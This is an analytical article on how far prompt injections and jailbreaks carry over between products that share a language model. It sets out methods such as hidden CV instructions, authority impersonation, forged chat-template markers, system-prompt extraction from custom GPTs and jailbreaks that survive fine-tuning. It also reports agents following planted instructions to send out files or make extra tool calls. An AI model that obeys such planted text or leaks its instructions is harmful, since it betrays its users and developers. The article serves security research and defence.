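# Reuse of prompt injections across products built on the same language model

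## Prompt injection and products built on a shared model

A prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The term dates from 2022. The weakness affects any application that gives a model outside text, including email assistants, coding tools, customer-service bots and browsers that fill in forms on request. Few of the companies behind these products train their own models. Most pay to use one from a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains a model and usually serves it to others. As a result, a large number of products run on a small number of models. An attacker who finds text that hijacks one product would naturally try the same text on the others.

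The weakness comes from how a model processes text. For each request, a product joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and perhaps a document or web page into one sequence. The model then predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word), adds it, and predicts again. Nothing in that procedure separates a command from material to work on. In December 2025, David C compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar, in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field on a web form and the database runs it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command and the user's input apart so that the database can never execute the input.

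Such a fix is not possible inside a language model. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to prioritize real instructions over text that only looks like instructions, or scan for suspicious content, and David C accepts that some of these steps make an attack harder. But each step tries to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make, and he thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

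His example is a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate adds hidden text to their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one text and may act on the candidate's instruction. This is an indirect prompt injection, which an attacker places in material the model reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a code file. The candidate does not use the tool, but if it had a chat box for applicants and the candidate typed the instruction there, the injection would be direct.

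Direct injection, in which the user types the attack, came first. In 2022 Perez and Ribeiro showed that users could make applications built on OpenAI's GPT-3 abandon their task or reveal the developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) introduced indirect injection, in which the attacker is not the user, as earlier research had assumed, but someone who plants text for the model to read. The paper demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. An attacker can put the text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into copying and pasting it themselves.

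Indirect injections matter more for reuse than direct ones, which affect the session of whoever types them. An indirect injection is placed on a web page or in an inbox and reaches any product that opens it, so an attacker can use a single web page to target a search assistant from one company and a browser agent from another with little further work.

### The layers of a product

The developer of the recruiter's tool adds other layers around the model, and each one affects what the candidate can achieve with a hidden line.

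| Layer | In the recruiter's tool | Who usually supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that scores the CV | The provider, in the same form to every developer |
| System prompt | Standing instructions: the scoring criteria, the format of the answer | The developer |
| Retrieved content | CVs, cover letters, emails from applicants | Outsiders, through the sources the developer connects |
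| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as a calendar or the applicant database | The developer, often through standard connectors |
| Filters | Checks on text going into or coming out of the model | The provider, the developer or a third party |
| Permissions | Which records the tool can open, and what it can do without approval | The developer and the business that installs the product |

Products vary a good deal in the rows below the first. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 working agents (products in which a model uses tools to carry out a task in several steps). People wrote the system prompt by hand, sometimes with a language model's help, in 79% of the 53 systems whose builders answered this question. About half the agents had prompts under 500 tokens, and a few had prompts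 over 10,000. The long prompts typically belonged to products for outside customers, whose developers had filled them with guardrails. Permissions also differed. One team let its agent write bug reports for engineers but gave it no way to change the live system, while another gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it.

What an attacker can do with a successful injection depends on the model's tools and permissions. According to David C, the possible damage is the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. If a recruiter's tool can only print a score, a successful injection will make it print a wrong one, but the same model with access to the company's mailbox could send out other candidates' details.

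Products can share more than a model, though. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents from public sources, 20 of which support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to a model. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to set up their own agents, runs only on OpenAI models, has customers fill in ready-made prompt templates, and includes an off-the-shelf protection layer called PurpleLlama. Two HubSpot customers may therefore have the same model and filter and much the same system prompt, and differ mainly in their data and permissions. By contrast, OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it in ChatGPT Agent.

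Staufer and colleagues found documented defences against prompt injection for only seven of the 30 agents, and no documented guardrails of any kind for nine. That may reflect poor documentation more than poor defences, because they relied on what companies had published and didn't test the agents.

### Hosted models, private copies and fine-tuned versions

Two products can be "built on the same model" in different senses. In the most common arrangement, the product sends its text over the internet to a model that the provider hosts. Every product that calls the same version gets its answers from the same weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds), and when the provider changes that version, it changes for everyone. Developers have little say in these changes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members discussing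 how little control firms can have over changes that outside vendors make, often at short notice.

A developer can instead download a model whose weights the provider has published and run a private copy. An unmodified copy has the same weaknesses as every other copy, but the provider cannot update it, so any fix depends on the developer. The developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. This changes the weights, and an injection that works on the original may or may not work on the fine-tuned version.

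Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used closed models, whose weights the provider does not release. The other three used open models, either to save money on heavy workloads or because regulation stopped them from sharing sensitive data. One of these three fine-tuned a model for infrastructure maintenance and ran it on processors the company already owned. Fourteen of the 20 teams did no further training, because a fine-tuned model needs costly retraining whenever the base version changes. Four of the five teams that fine-tuned on examples also kept an off-the-shelf model in the product. These interviews suggest that using an unmodified hosted model is the normal case. They can't establish its market share, because the sample was small, mostly from the Americas, and first recruited through the researchers' own contacts.

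Many products also run on several models. Of the 22 surveyed systems with an answer on this point, 59% combined two or more. Some teams route simple subtasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so an injection that hijacks the first model may reach a different one at the next step. Other teams keep an old version running because the new one breaks their prompts, so any weaknesses in the old version can persist in the product well after its successor appears.

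### How concentrated model use is

In *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief with data to April 2026, the OECD describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic but says data on market shares are difficult to obtain.

For *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked financial firms, their AI vendors and their regulators which providers' models they used. Of the 615 institutions that answered, 423 (69%) named OpenAI, 47% named Google and 32% named Anthropic. Among the financial firms alone, 76% named OpenAI, 57% Google and 35% Anthropic, and only 5% used no such model.

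These percentages add up to more than 100 because each institution could name several providers. They don't measure how much each model is used. They also don't show that any two institutions use the same model, because the questionnaire's OpenAI option covered a range of products, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. Within this sample, the share of institutions using any one OpenAI model is therefore at most 69%. Participation was voluntary, smaller firms made up a relatively large part of the sample, and the answers date from October 2025 to January 2026, which is some time ago in this market.

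Staufer and colleagues counted products, which is closer to what an attacker cares about. They write in their introduction that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google respectively, but in their detailed findings they write only "the majority". The weaker claim is safer, since five of the agents come from companies incorporated in China, and they also report that Chinese developers run their own models. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among providers, so two installations of the same product can run on different models.

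There are economic reasons to expect concentration to last. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, pointed out that a leading model is expensive to train but each further use costs very little, so the average cost falls as use grows. This favours a few large producers. They also warned that running one model, or a small set, throughout the economy creates systemic vulnerability, an old worry about software in general.

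The set of leading models is much less stable. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, and found that a developer typically has a model among the best for the price for only a few months. An injection that depends on one model version should therefore stop working sooner, at least against products whose developers keep upgrading the model.

### What one discovery buys

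An attacker's work may divide much as a provider's costs do, into a part done once and a part repeated for each product. The attacker finds a working injection once, by trial and error, then adapts and delivers it to each further product. If the injection works on most products that share the model, even a long and expensive search can be worthwhile because the attacker can reuse the result. If it works only on the product where the attacker found it, the attacker has to repeat the search for every target and gains nothing from the shared model.

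Which of these cases applies depends on the reuse rate, the probability that an injection found on one product works on another product that reads it. The rate covers only products that read the injection, so a web page that no assistant opens is not evidence about reuse either way. The work of getting a product to open the page counts as per-target effort.

David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection, and he advises developers to watch for failed tool calls, which could reveal the early attempts. If an attacker refines an injection on one product and then reuses it on another, those traces are left on the first product, and the second product's developer sees only the finished text.

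Experiments usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack achieves its goal. The rate means little without its denominator. Suppose testers send one injection ten times to each of five products and it succeeds in 20 of the 50 attempts, or 40%. If it worked every time on two products and never on the other three, sending it again doesn't help the attacker, and those three products are at little risk from it. If it instead worked four times in ten on each product, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts against any one of them has a less than 1% chance of failing every time.

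## Which parts of an injection carry over to another product

The hidden line in the candidate's CV helps the candidate only if it reaches the model (delivery), gets the model to treat it as an instruction (the override part), and contains a request that the recruiter's tool can carry out (the action part). Each part of an injection depends on something different in the product, so an injection can fail on a second product because of one part even if the other two would have worked.

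Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, divide injections in nearly the same way, separating how the text reaches the model, how the attacker wrote it to make the model comply, and what the attacker wants the model to do. They collected 444,498 attack texts from 20 public datasets and, where the wording allowed it, separated a reusable template from the words that state the request. An attacker using a template keeps the override part fixed and changes the action part for each target.

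Delivery depends on what the product reads. A line in a CV never reaches a coding tool, and of two products that open the same web page, one may pass the model the full HTML and the other only the words. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports that this choice affects how often injections succeed more than model size alone does. HTML includes styling and comments that can show when text is hidden from human readers, and stronger models make better use of these clues. Injections succeeded less often with HTML, but this result is partly misleading because in many cases the model failed before it produced a usable answer.

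The override part depends mostly on the model's weights and on the format in which the model receives messages. Providers train their models to rank sources of text. The developer's instructions rank above the user's, and web pages, emails and tool output have no authority. The override part has to make text from the bottom of this ranking pass for text from higher up. It might say that the model's earlier task is finished, claim to come from someone in charge, or imitate the markers around a genuine instruction. According to Damianakis and Psounis, drawing on earlier work, a model's weaknesses depend more on its family and training than on its capability. Two products that call the same hosted version of a model share all of that training, so the override part is the most likely of the three to carry over.

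Whether the action part of an injection carries over depends on the other product's tools and permissions. An instruction to forward the inbox fails in a product without email access. An instruction to recommend the candidate needs no tools, so it could work in any product that writes candidate assessments.

### The reuse rate as a product of three probabilities

Even if all three parts fit, a filter before or after the model can still stop the attack. For a product that reads the injection, the reuse rate is therefore:

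q = P(override works) × P(action is available) × P(nothing blocks it)

The first term is the probability that when the model receives the text, it follows it. The second is the probability that the product has a suitable tool and permission to use it without asking anyone, given that the override works. The third is the probability that the filters let everything through, given that the override works and the action is available. Delivery is outside the formula because q only covers products that read the text.

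Suppose, for illustration, that the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. Then q = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14. If an injection reaches 1,000 products, the attacker can expect the override to work on about 500 of them. About 200 of those can carry out the action, and filters stop about 60 of the 200, so the injection succeeds on about 140.

The second and third terms must be conditional because a product's features tend to be correlated. A developer who gives an agent access to the company's mailbox may also take more care over its filters. If filters let the attack through on 70% of all products but on only 40% of those that can send email, the attack succeeds on 80 products rather than 140.

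The attacker can also raise the second term by adapting the action part. With a template, they might ask a mail assistant to forward a message and a coding tool to change a file. If 90% of products can then carry out the requested action, q rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.315, so adapted reuse has a higher rate than verbatim reuse.

### Why an injection sometimes fails where it worked before

A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and products commonly pick among the likely ones at random. The same email can therefore make the same mail assistant forward a message on one run and write an ordinary summary on the next. Early tokens matter most, since a model that has begun to write a summary will probably continue it. Because responses vary between runs, Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's objective as a probability over the model's sampled responses.

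Most failed attacks also fail without the model explicitly refusing them. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on 40 tasks, counted an average of 19.6% of attack runs as compromised when a language model judged them, and 15.4% under a simpler rule-based check. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs.

Because the outcome is random, an attacker can gain by trying again, but repetition improves only the first term of the formula. Suppose the override works with probability 0.5 each time a given product reads the text, and the product reads three copies. If the attempts are independent, at least one override works with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. With the other two terms unchanged, the overall rate becomes 0.875 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.245, or 245 products in 1,000. More copies can't raise the rate above 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, because sending the email again doesn't give the product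 a missing tool or remove a filter that catches this text every time.

### How the surrounding text changes the result

Products with identical weights can still behave differently, because each token the model generates depends on everything before it. The system prompt, the user's request and the other documents all differ between products, and any of them can weaken the injection's override.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on four tasks with long documents: reviewing a scientific paper, screening a CV, reviewing a code change, and summarising an email thread. Each task used 100 synthetic documents. The simplest attack only added the attacker's instruction to the document. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, it succeeded in 100% of the paper reviews, 34% of the code reviews and 21% of the email summaries.

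The surrounding text accounts for only part of this difference. The attacker wanted a high score in the first job, an approval in the second and a link in the third, and these may not be equally hard to get. The model also approved 13% of the code changes without any attack. An attacker who moves from one product to another faces all of these factors at once, so the difference is still relevant to reuse, even though the experiment can't show which factor was responsible.

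Liu and colleagues also tried an override that impersonates someone in authority. It raised success on the same model to 70% for email summaries and 87% for code reviews. But they had to choose a different authority for each job, such as conference organisers for papers and senior engineers for code. A message from conference organisers would look odd in a code review, so a stronger override may carry over less well to other products.

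The position of the injected text matters most when the model reads material from many sources. *ObliInjection* (Wang, Jia and Gong, 2025) studies attackers who control one item among several, such as one of 100 customer reviews that a model is summarising. Older attacks usually assume that the injected text comes last. If it lands in the middle, the clean reviews after it cause the model to return to its task. An older attack that combines several standard tricks succeeded in only 5.9% of trials with customer reviews, averaged over seven open models.

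Wang and colleagues then used the models' weights to search for text that would work in any order, and success with the reviews rose to 99.0%. Each text has a fixed request in the middle, a prefix that gets the model to ignore what comes before, and a suffix that does the same for what comes after. They developed each text on ten tasks and tried it on 90 others of the same kind, with the same model. On those 90, success averaged between 96% and 98% for each of the three kinds of task: summarising reviews, summarising news and answering questions from documents.

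So an attacker can prepare an override part for surroundings they haven't seen. The experiment is strong evidence for reuse, but the setting was favourable because the attacker only wanted the model to print a fixed sentence, which needs no tools, and the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. Wang and colleagues also searched for the prefix and suffix around one request, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would work around another.

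An override can still work when a developer tries to weaken it by formatting the input more clearly. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded 96.3% of the time even when they labelled each review as a separate review. Clearer formatting may disrupt less carefully prepared attacks more easily.

Products also differ in their reasoning settings. Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often choose how much of this to allow. Extra steps could help a model detect that an instruction came from a document, but that may not stop the model from following it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* describes models that warned about an injection and followed it anyway. It is unclear whether more reasoning would raise or lower the reuse rate overall.

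### Message formats

Before a model receives a conversation, software puts markers around each message to show whether it comes from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Each model family has its own set of markers, called a chat template (different from an attacker's template), and learns in training what they mean. In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) put imitation markers inside a tool's output, so that the attacker's text looked like a new message from the user.

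The tests used two benchmarks of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, the average success rate across six open models rose from 5.2% for injections written in plain text to 32.1% for injections written in each model's own format. The table gives the share of AgentDojo test cases in which the agent carried out every step the attacker asked for.

| Target model | Plain text | The model's own format | Most successful format from another model |
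|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (Alibaba) | 17.5% | 54.8% | 47.0% (Kimi-K2) |
| GPT-oss (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 51.4% | 10.8% (Qwen-3) |
| Llama-4 (Meta) | 1.0% | 19.0% | 11.6% (Qwen-3) |
| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | 0.3% | 20.3% | 3.3% (Llama-4) |
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | 5.9% | 29.3% | 15.5% (Qwen-3) |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | 6.2% | 19.3% | 6.7% (Qwen-3) |

Attacks written in the target model's own format worked best in every comparison, often by a wide margin. Chang and colleagues also measured how similar the formats were and found that an attack was more likely to work if its format resembled the target's. Qwen-3 and Kimi-K2 have similar formats, and each was fairly vulnerable to attacks in the other's. The trend was much weaker for GPT-oss, which mostly resisted attacks in other models' formats.

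An injection in the wrong format can succeed less often than one in plain text. On InjecAgent, plain-text injections succeeded against Llama-4 in 50.1% of cases, while injections in the six foreign formats succeeded in between 14.0% and 40.5%.

The same pattern appeared in closed models, whose formats are not public. GPT-4o followed 6.4% of plain-text attacks on AgentDojo and 40.1% of those written in the format of GPT-oss, another OpenAI model. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the two models' formats are similar. All of these models now have successors, so the exact percentages are dated. But products that share a model normally share its format too, so an attacker who has found the right markers for one product has probably found them for the rest.

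The action part of an injection doesn't always need a product's exact tool names, although the product must have a tool that can do the job. In one variant of their experiments, Chang and colleagues added a forged note that the model needed to use tools. On InjecAgent, they assumed the attacker knew which tools the agent had, so the note included their names. On AgentDojo, the note referred only to "certain tools", but the success rate still rose from 29.3% to 44.2% for Kimi-K2 and from 20.3% to 36.0% for GLM-4.5. It fell slightly for GPT-oss, from 51.4% to 47.4%.

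Chang and colleagues tested two filters that delete a tool's entire output when they detect something suspicious in it. The filters reduced the attacks' success, but the agent then often couldn't finish the user's task. A developer who wants a useful product may set such a filter loosely, which raises the third term of the formula. A narrower filter could remove only the imitation markers. But when the researchers randomly altered 10% of the characters in the markers to get past such a filter, the attacks still succeeded more often than plain-text injections on the three models they tested.

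### Fine-tuned versions of a shared model

The best evidence on whether an override survives fine-tuning comes from jailbreaks, which are texts that get a model to produce material it was trained to refuse. Jailbreaks attack this safety training rather than the developer or user instructions that an injection overrides.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, made five fine-tuned versions of each of eight open chat models, using data on general instructions, coding and mathematics. They built jailbreaks for 100 harmful requests with full access to the original model but no access to the fine-tuned version under attack. They defined the transfer success rate as the share of these jailbreaks that worked on both the original and the fine-tuned version.

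With GCG, a standard method that uses a model's weights to search for effective text, the average rate ranged from 9.4% to 39.6%, depending on the original model. Tan and colleagues raised the rate to between 62.6% and 89.0% with their own method. It uses other fine-tuned versions of the same model to identify which internal patterns accompany jailbreaks that still work after fine-tuning, then searches for text that produces those patterns.

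These figures understate how much carries over, because they count jailbreaks that never worked on the original model. GCG succeeded on 45% of requests against the original Llama-2-7B, and on 24.4% against both the original and a fine-tuned version. If both figures describe the same set of jailbreaks, about 54% of those that worked on the original (24.4 / 45) also worked on a fine-tuned version. The same calculation gives roughly 36% to 56% across the eight models, and about 80% for the new method on Llama-2-7B. These percentages are closer to the first term of the reuse formula, since an attacker would normally reuse only text that had already worked somewhere.

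Jailbreaks usually transferred best to versions of the model the researchers had built them on, which suggests that fine-tuned models inherit weaknesses specific to the original model. But the new method also often succeeded more than 60% of the time on versions of an unrelated model, so some of its success must come from weaknesses that many models share.

The type of fine-tuning made only a moderate difference. For versions trained on the same general-purpose data, the new method had these transfer success rates across the eight models:

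| Change to the model | Transfer success rate |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 62–83% |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone | 66–85% |
| Further training on human preferences | 54–76% |
| Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory | 57–86% |

Most of these models are small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues also tested two with 70 billion and found rates of 52% to 64%, but only with LoRA. They acknowledge that full fine-tuning might give a different result at that size. Their standard fine-tuning was also light, with one pass through the data. Varying the number of passes and the learning rate on one model made little difference, but a company that trains much longer on its own specialised data could end up with a model that differs more from the original.

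Injections may not survive fine-tuning as well as jailbreaks do. Tan and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model's internal safety patterns largely intact, so jailbreaks that bypass those patterns still work. An injection depends on how the model treats instructions inside the material it is given, and a developer's training examples could easily change that. If every example shows the model summarising an email and ignoring any requests in it, the model may learn to ignore an attacker's request too.

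Some researchers fine-tune models to resist injections, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues attacked two versions of Llama-3-8B trained this way and succeeded 77.9% and 63.8% of the time, compared with 99.4% on the ordinary version. They built new attack text for each version, so text carried over from the ordinary one would probably have done worse. Attacks on MetaSecAlign 8B, another such model, had succeeded close to 0% of the time on benchmarks with short documents. But when Liu and colleagues tested a stock attack on it using long synthetic papers, the attack succeeded every time, as it had on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

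## Tests of one injection on many products with the same model

The largest tests of one attack on many products used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up without writing code. The builder writes instructions and can upload files, switch on features such as web search, and connect outside services. OpenAI launched custom GPTs in November 2023, and people have since created more than 3 million, according to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Custom GPTs all run on OpenAI's models, so a researcher can send the same text to thousands of them and count how many the attack succeeds against.

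### Custom GPTs

Soon after the launch, Yu, Shu and colleagues tested 216 custom GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 by other builders (*Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, 2023). They tried to make each one reveal its system prompt and any files its builder had uploaded. They allowed up to three attempts per attack, partly because ChatGPT sometimes gave a truncated answer the first time. They extracted the system prompt from 210 of the 216 (97.2%) and files from all 24 GPTs where they tried to.

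Yu and colleagues adapted the attack slightly. They chose the wording according to what they wanted and whether the GPT had a code interpreter (a feature that lets it run programs), and they filled in the file names, which an OpenAI interface exposed at the time. A script could do all of this, so adapting the attack took very little work per target.

The builder's choices still made some difference. All six failures were on GPTs without a code interpreter. Four of the researchers then wrote new attacks for test GPTs that carried a popular defensive prompt, and each had ten tries. All four extracted the system prompt from the version with a code interpreter, but only one extracted it from the version without.

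In *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) used the same attack prompts on every custom GPT they tested. They drew a 5% sample from a catalogue of about 349,000 custom GPTs, found 14,904 still available, and wrote one prompt for each of seven threats. One prompt is a request for the system prompt. The others are mostly jailbreaks, such as requests for a phishing email or a keylogger, so they are less relevant to prompt injection.

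The abstract gives the leak rate as 92.20%, while the body of the paper gives 92.90%. The counts for each category of GPT support the higher figure, but they add up to about 4,318 leaks among roughly 4,648 GPTs, which is about a third of the stated sample of 14,904. The shortfall seems to come from two catch-all categories, from which the researchers analysed only 200 GPTs each. The smaller sample probably doesn't change the result much, since the leak rate was between 88.5% and 95.3% in every category.

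Wei and colleagues tested 10,000 custom GPTs in stages. Simple prompts, with up to ten tries, extracted the instructions from 9,515. Prompts that disguised the request as another task, such as translation, worked on 161 more. The researchers then refined their prompts by hand and extracted the instructions from 217 of the remaining 324. An attacker could therefore extract the instructions from about 97% of these GPTs with ready-made prompts and would need to refine prompts by hand only for the rest.

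About a fifth of the GPTs had instructions to keep their prompt confidential, but 77.5% of these still revealed it in response to the simple prompts. Longer defences worked better, especially those that included examples of attacks and a fixed reply to them. Developers can therefore lower the reuse rate with a better system prompt, but few of the developers of these GPTs had done so.

### Why leak rates overstate reuse

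Besides a model, custom GPTs share ChatGPT's interface, built-in tools and filters. According to Wei and colleagues, OpenAI also starts every custom GPT's instructions with the same sentence. The attack prompts in their study often refer to that sentence, as does the one that Ogundoyin and colleagues used. A developer who builds a product on the same model through OpenAI's API writes the system prompt from scratch, so these attacks would refer to a sentence that isn't there. For predicting what happens in someone else's product, thousands of custom GPTs may therefore be closer to one product with different settings than to thousands of separate products.

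Leaking a system prompt is also about the easiest thing an attacker can ask for, because the text is already in the model's context and the model only has to print it. In the formula for the reuse rate, the probability that the action is available is therefore 1. An attack that forwards an email depends on all three terms of the formula, so a 93% leak rate is little evidence of how often such an attack would work. These were also direct injections, which matter less for reuse than indirect ones.

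The jailbreak results suggest that reuse is less reliable when the request depends more on the product's purpose. The keystroke-recorder prompt worked on 88.3% of programming GPTs but 39.1% of image-generation GPTs. A request for a manipulative message to steal someone's login worked on 93.8% of productivity GPTs and 55.2% of programming ones. Each comparison used the same text, so the differences presumably come from the builders' instructions and settings, although some GPTs may have run on different model versions.

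Ogundoyin and colleagues also sent the same seven prompts to eight of OpenAI's standard models. None leaked a system prompt or wrote the phishing email, which 91.2% of the custom GPTs wrote. The researchers conclude that customisation weakens a model's defences. But the leak comparison is hard to interpret, since a standard model in ChatGPT has no builder's instructions to reveal. The phishing comparison is more informative, though it uses only one yes-or-no result for each standard model.

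Only one of the eight standard models, ChatGPT-4, appears to be a reasonable match for the custom GPTs. When the researchers asked 135 of the most and least resistant custom GPTs what they ran on, every one that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo, though a model's account of its own version is weak evidence. ChatGPT-4 resisted the phishing request that most custom GPTs obeyed, but it complied with a prompt to adopt an unrestricted persona, which worked on only 6.0% of custom GPTs. An attacker who tested these two prompts on ChatGPT-4 would therefore have wrongly predicted how most custom GPTs respond to them.

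### One template in many simulated scenarios

Agents with tools are a harder test. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each scenario had its own system prompt, rules and simulated tools. In one, a medical clerk agent could look up 100 patients' records but wasn't allowed to show a user anyone else's.

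Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded, or around 3.4%. The success rate was 12.7% when the organisers counted user sessions instead of attempts. It was 27.1% for indirect injections and 5.7% for direct ones, which is some evidence that planted text can succeed more often than text typed by users. But the two kinds of attack had different goals, so the comparison is rough.

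These percentages don't measure reuse, because participants got immediate feedback and could adjust their text to the agent they were attacking. Most of the successful attacks were tailored to one scenario and one model. To find the exceptions, the researchers looked for groups of nearly identical texts that had achieved different goals.

One of the attacks is a template with a slot for the harmful request. Sent as a single message, it worked for 58% of the goals tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The rate was 33% on both Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each model, the override part stayed the same while the system prompt, tools and action part changed, which is how an attacker would reuse a template in practice.

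There is reason to think that the rates would be lower on real products. The researchers picked this template out of tens of thousands of successful attacks because it worked so widely, and a template chosen this way will tend to do better in the scenarios used to choose it than in new ones. The selection is still realistic, since an attacker would also keep their best template.

The scenarios were also less varied than 44 real products would be. The same organisers designed all of them for one platform, and every goal was achievable by design, since participants eventually achieved each one on every model. Many real products would lack the tool that the attacker needs, and some would have a filter that the organisers didn't think to include.

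### Fitted and reused attacks on the same tasks

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) provide some evidence in *Learning to Inject* of how much an attacker loses by reusing text instead of writing a new attack for each target, although their main aim was to automate the search for injections. Their AutoInject system trains a small language model by trial and error to write a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which follows a fixed message containing the attacker's request. They tested it on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. Combining each user task with several possible attacks gives 949 test cases.

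The table compares AutoInject's suffixes, which are fitted to each case, with two kinds of reused text, a stock template and a few reused suffixes. The stock template is a hand-written message from AgentDojo that impersonates the user and asks the model to do something else first. The reused suffixes appeared repeatedly during training, and the table gives the best result among them for each model.

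| Model | Stock template | Best reused suffix | Suffix fitted to each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 23.6% | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 5.6% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.2% | 4.8% | 48.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 8.0% | 1.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.2% | 0.6% | 11.5% |

Fitted attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as the stock template on the same model. Part of this advantage comes from repetition, because AutoInject could make up to 260 attempts on each case. The attacker has to pay for those attempts, and on a live product they could attract attention.

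The figures for the reused suffixes are harder to interpret, because Chen and colleagues describe the fixed message before the suffix as a plain instruction in one place and as the impersonation template in another. Without any suffix, the plain instruction works on 0.5% of cases on Gemini-2.5-flash and the impersonation template on 23.6%. If the fixed message was the plain instruction, the best reused suffix helped a good deal, but if it was the template, the suffix made the attack worse. The stock template is therefore better evidence about reuse, even though Chen and colleagues included it only as a baseline.

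In a further experiment, they trained suffixes on GPT-5-nano using banking tasks, then froze the suffixes. They tested them with one fixed goal on all 16 banking tasks, and with several goals on eight cases drawn from all four areas.

| Target model | One goal, 16 banking tasks | Several goals, eight cases from four areas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
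| Gemini-2.0-flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-nano | Not reported | 10.0% |

Surprisingly, the success rate was higher in unfamiliar areas for all four models with both results, most likely because the goals weren't equally hard. All 16 banking tasks used the same goal, which some of these models may be good at resisting, while the eight mixed cases included other goals. The experiment therefore can't show how moving to a new kind of task affects the attacker's success rate, and eight cases is also a small sample.

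Only the GPT-5-nano row keeps the model the same. Its 10.0% is about 12 successes in 120 tests (15 suffixes on eight cases each). Chen and colleagues took the suffixes from the banking cases where training had gone best, so suffixes that did well on their original task seem to have usually failed on others, even with the same model.

Reusing an injection across areas also interfered with the user's own task. On Gemini-2.5-flash, the agent completed 50% of user tasks without an attack and 6.7% with one. A user whose assistant stops doing its job is more likely to investigate, which is a problem for an attacker who hopes to reuse the text elsewhere.

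### The same model in seven coding tools

AgentDojo changes the task but keeps the surrounding software the same. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) did nearly the reverse in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, running one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, in seven agent frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. A framework is the software that writes the system prompt, offers the model its tools and carries out its tool calls.

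Their paper is mainly about malicious code hidden in tool updates, which needs no prompt injection. For comparison, they also tested an injection in which the update adds text to the tool's description instructing the model to make an extra tool call. The user always wanted a piece of text cleaned up. The attacker had three goals: to send out a file of fake credentials, place an order through a test service, and overwrite a research note. The researchers planned 100 tasks for each goal in each framework.

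In Claude Code, the model made the extra call in 297 of 300 tasks. In OpenCode, it made the extra call in none of 300, although the records show that the instruction and the necessary tools were present in both. Averaged over all frameworks and goals, the injection achieved its goal 20.2% of the time, and Claude Code alone accounts for about half of that average. (The paper's introduction implies a somewhat lower average than its results section, so the counts for individual frameworks are safer to rely on.)

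This is the clearest evidence that two products with the same model can respond to an injection in opposite ways. Kan and colleagues suggest that each framework's prompts and organisation affect whether the model treats the added instruction as part of its normal procedure. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by moving one framework's system prompt into another.

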